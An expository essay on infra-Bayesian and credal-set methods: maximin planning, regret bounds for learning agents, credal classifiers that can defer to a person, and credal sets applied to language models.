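Planning for the worst case makes most sense when something in the environment can predict the agent. Suppose a quizmaster has two yes-or-no questions and will ask a contestant one of them. The contestant thinks the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, whichever question he gets. He wins 1.10 if he is right, loses 1 if he is wrong, and may decline to answer. He expects to gain 0.05 on average, so he answers. But the quizmaster can predict his guesses and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. The contestant wins only if he would get both questions right, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 0.475 on average. An infra-Bayesian contestant whose credal set includes every way of picking the question declines. A precise contestant would decline only if he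 already suspected a trick.

Maximin planning also gives each policy a single value, so an infra-Bayesian agent, like any other maximin agent, has complete preferences over policies despite its uncertainty. Infra-Bayesian planning alone therefore cannot produce what Thornley wants, which is an AI system with no preference about when it shuts down.

### Payoffs on branches that did not occur

Updating each distribution separately can make a maximin agent abandon its plan, as happened with White's painted coin. The agent planned to pay 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, but refused the bet after looking at the coin. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by having the agent remember what its plan would have earned if it had seen something else.

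After learning E, the agent values an action a at

min [p(E) E_p(a | E) + b_p],

where the minimum is over the distributions p in its original set. The number b_p is the plan's expected payoff under p if E does not happen, multiplied by the probability that it does not. The agent does not discard this part, and it does not rescale p(E) to 1 separately for each distribution.

In the table, Y means that the side marked "X" is on top. The agent planned to take the bet whether Y turned out to be true or false, and has just learned that Y is true. In each sum, the first number comes from the case where Y is true and the second from the case where it is false.

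| | If X has probability 0.1 | If X has probability 0.9 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | −0.15 + 0.25 = 0.1 | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refuse | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0 − 0.15 = −0.15 | −0.15 |

The agent takes the bet, as it planned, and has no reason to avoid looking at the coin. Gilboa and Schmeidler described an equivalent rule in 1993. Kosoy sees the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as combining imprecise probability with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards.

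A drawback of the rule is that the agent's choice depends on payoffs it can no longer receive. This violates Decision-Tree Separability, as does Thornley's policy for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent also no longer carries forward a pure state of belief, because b_p depends on its plan and its values. Kosoy accepts that sticking to an earlier plan is not always best, since an agent may have reason to trust its later reasoning more.

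### How fast can such an agent learn?

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns only from the results. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcome distributions. She makes four main assumptions:

- Each credal set restricts only the average outcome.
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 800".
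- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too quickly.
- A limited number of unknown parameters describe all the hypotheses, and they enter the equations linearly.

Her algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed payoff and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome lets it shorten the list substantially, then repeats the process. Each time, the agent either does well because the guarantee was accurate or learns something because it wasn't.

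Over N rounds, Kosoy proves that the expected regret is at most of order

R S⁻¹ D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √N + D_Z² C,

ignoring logarithmic factors. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of equations and C is the range of possible rewards. R measures the size of the hypotheses, and S measures the angle at which the credal sets meet the boundary of the space of outcomes. The number of arms does not appear, so there can be infinitely many. Average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

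If there is a gap, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, N. Having a gap means roughly that whenever a bad arm looks best under an overoptimistic hypothesis, the hypothesis's predictions for that arm differ clearly from the truth. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies √N by about 32 but only doubles the logarithm.

The restriction to equations is a serious limit because it excludes sets defined by inequalities, such as the coin whose chance of heads runs from 0.3 to 0.7. With only two outcomes, a credal set that meets Kosoy's assumption must contain either a single distribution or all of them. She shows that inequalities can make learning very slow. In one family of examples with D dimensions, regret grows at least about as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)) in the limiting case. With 21 dimensions this is N^0.9, so average regret hardly falls.

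Appel and Kosoy allow any closed convex credal set, so they cover the coin. Their algorithm keeps an estimate of how the environment will respond and chooses actions that either earn nearly the guaranteed payoff or help to show which hypotheses are wrong. They prove that

regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec(ε) measures how much the agent can lose per round under hypotheses it can barely tell apart from its estimate. β limits the estimate's total inaccuracy, α limits its total optimism, and δ is the chance that either limit fails.

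The learner's optimism needs a separate limit because an estimate can fit a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if the hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm always pays 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 fits the hypothesis but is too high every time.

For a finite list of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy produce the estimate with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds conflict with it. An extra, pessimistic bettor makes money if the odds are too optimistic. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than this total, which limits the market's total error. Regardless of the number of rounds, with δ = 0.01, β is at most 12.2 for 1,000 hypotheses and at most 19.1 for a million.

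Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, where the environment can choose among several distributions at every step. They assume a limit on the total reward per episode and obtain regret of order H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew faster with T, as T^(2/3), but depended less on the number of states. If we adjust the earlier bound for the limit on rewards and ignore constants, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions. Both bounds are guarantees, so either algorithm might do much better in practice.

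Neither work shows that such an agent can be built with a reasonable amount of computation. Kosoy does not analyze computing time. Appel and Kosoy say that their reinforcement learning algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could match its dependence on T. For problems with only a few arms, existing adversarial bandit algorithms already give guarantees without assuming a stable environment, so the new theory matters most when there are many arms or many steps.

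*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that may predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes in N rounds is constant, grows as √N, or grows as N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

### Classifiers that can decline to answer

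A credal classifier predicts a set of distributions over labels and can return more than one label. For example, a spam filter might use Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2. If two of the three messages containing a certain word were spam, the probability that the next such message is spam ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, so the filter returns both labels. After 20 spam messages out of 30, the range is 0.625 to about 0.69, and the filter returns "spam". A precise filter that starts by treating every spam rate as equally likely returns "spam" in both cases.

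A simple method is to train several neural networks and use the range of their predictions. Other methods train a network to predict the range directly, or distil several networks into one to save computation. Suppose a classifier labels images, and a correct label is worth 1, a wrong label 0, and passing the image to a person 0.8. The table compares a maximin classifier with an ordinary ensemble, which averages its networks' predictions.

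| Networks' probabilities for "cat" | Average | Ordinary ensemble | Maximin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90 | Says "cat" | Says "cat" |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | Asks a person | Asks a person |
| 0.30, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.70 | Asks a person | Asks a person |
| 0.70, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.88 | Says "cat" | Asks a person |

In the last two rows, the classifier may either say "cat" or ask a person under maximality, because each option is better according to some of the networks. Designers who want it to always ask a person when the networks disagree therefore have to add that rule and justify it.

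### Are ordinary ensembles enough?

The table supports the objection that credal methods are unnecessary. An ordinary ensemble can also decline to answer, and the spread of its predictions can distinguish an ambiguous image (the second row) from one its networks disagree about (the third). The two classifiers differ only in the last row, where the least confident network determines the maximin classifier's answer. This becomes a bigger problem as the ensemble grows, because adding networks usually makes the average more stable but never narrows the range. One badly trained network among a hundred can make the maximin classifier ask for help constantly. Designers can discard outliers, but then the answer depends on which ones they discard.

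In their developers' tests, credal Bayesian neural networks did better than an ensemble of Bayesian neural networks at predicting motion for self-driving cars and modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas. Such results are evidence for credal sets only if both methods could abstain equally often. Suppose a credal classifier declines to label 20% of images and labels 98% of the rest correctly. This does not show that it is better than an ensemble that labels every image with 93% accuracy, because the ensemble might also reach 98% if it skipped the 20% it was least sure of.

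The amount of computation a credal set requires depends on which combinations of probabilities it allows. Suppose the chance of heads could be either 0.3 or 0.7 on each of 30 tosses, which gives about a billion combinations. If all of them are possible, a planner can work backwards and find the worst case one toss at a time. If only some are possible, for instance because the bias never changes, the planner may have to evaluate whole plans. Allowing every combination anyway makes the computation easier, but it also makes the agent more cautious.

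Credal sets have a clearer advantage when the data come from several sources. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets, such as scans from different hospitals, and derives limits on a model's error that generalise the classical limits. If the next hospital could resemble any of the earlier ones, a model that does well under every distribution in the set is safer than one that does well on average. But the set does not protect against a hospital whose scanner is unlike all the others.

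The theory also needs assumptions about the models. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) sketches a bound that assumes at least one available model makes no errors under at least one distribution in the set. This assumption is a weaker form of realizability, but still demanding, because real classifiers almost always make some errors.

Researchers have also begun to apply credal sets to language models. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) uses them to look for gaps in calibration, and *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) considers when a model should commit to a meaning. Asking a model the same question many times only estimates one distribution over its answers. To get a set, we can vary the wording or fine-tune several copies of the model. Suppose a model dates an event to 1912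 in 80% of its answers to one wording, 50% to another and 30% to a third. The range from 0.3 to 0.8 is a good reason to check the date. But copies of a model learn from much the same text, so they may all repeat the same error. If every version gives the wrong year at least 95% of the time, the credal set is narrow and the average is confident, so neither the set nor the average reveals the mistake.
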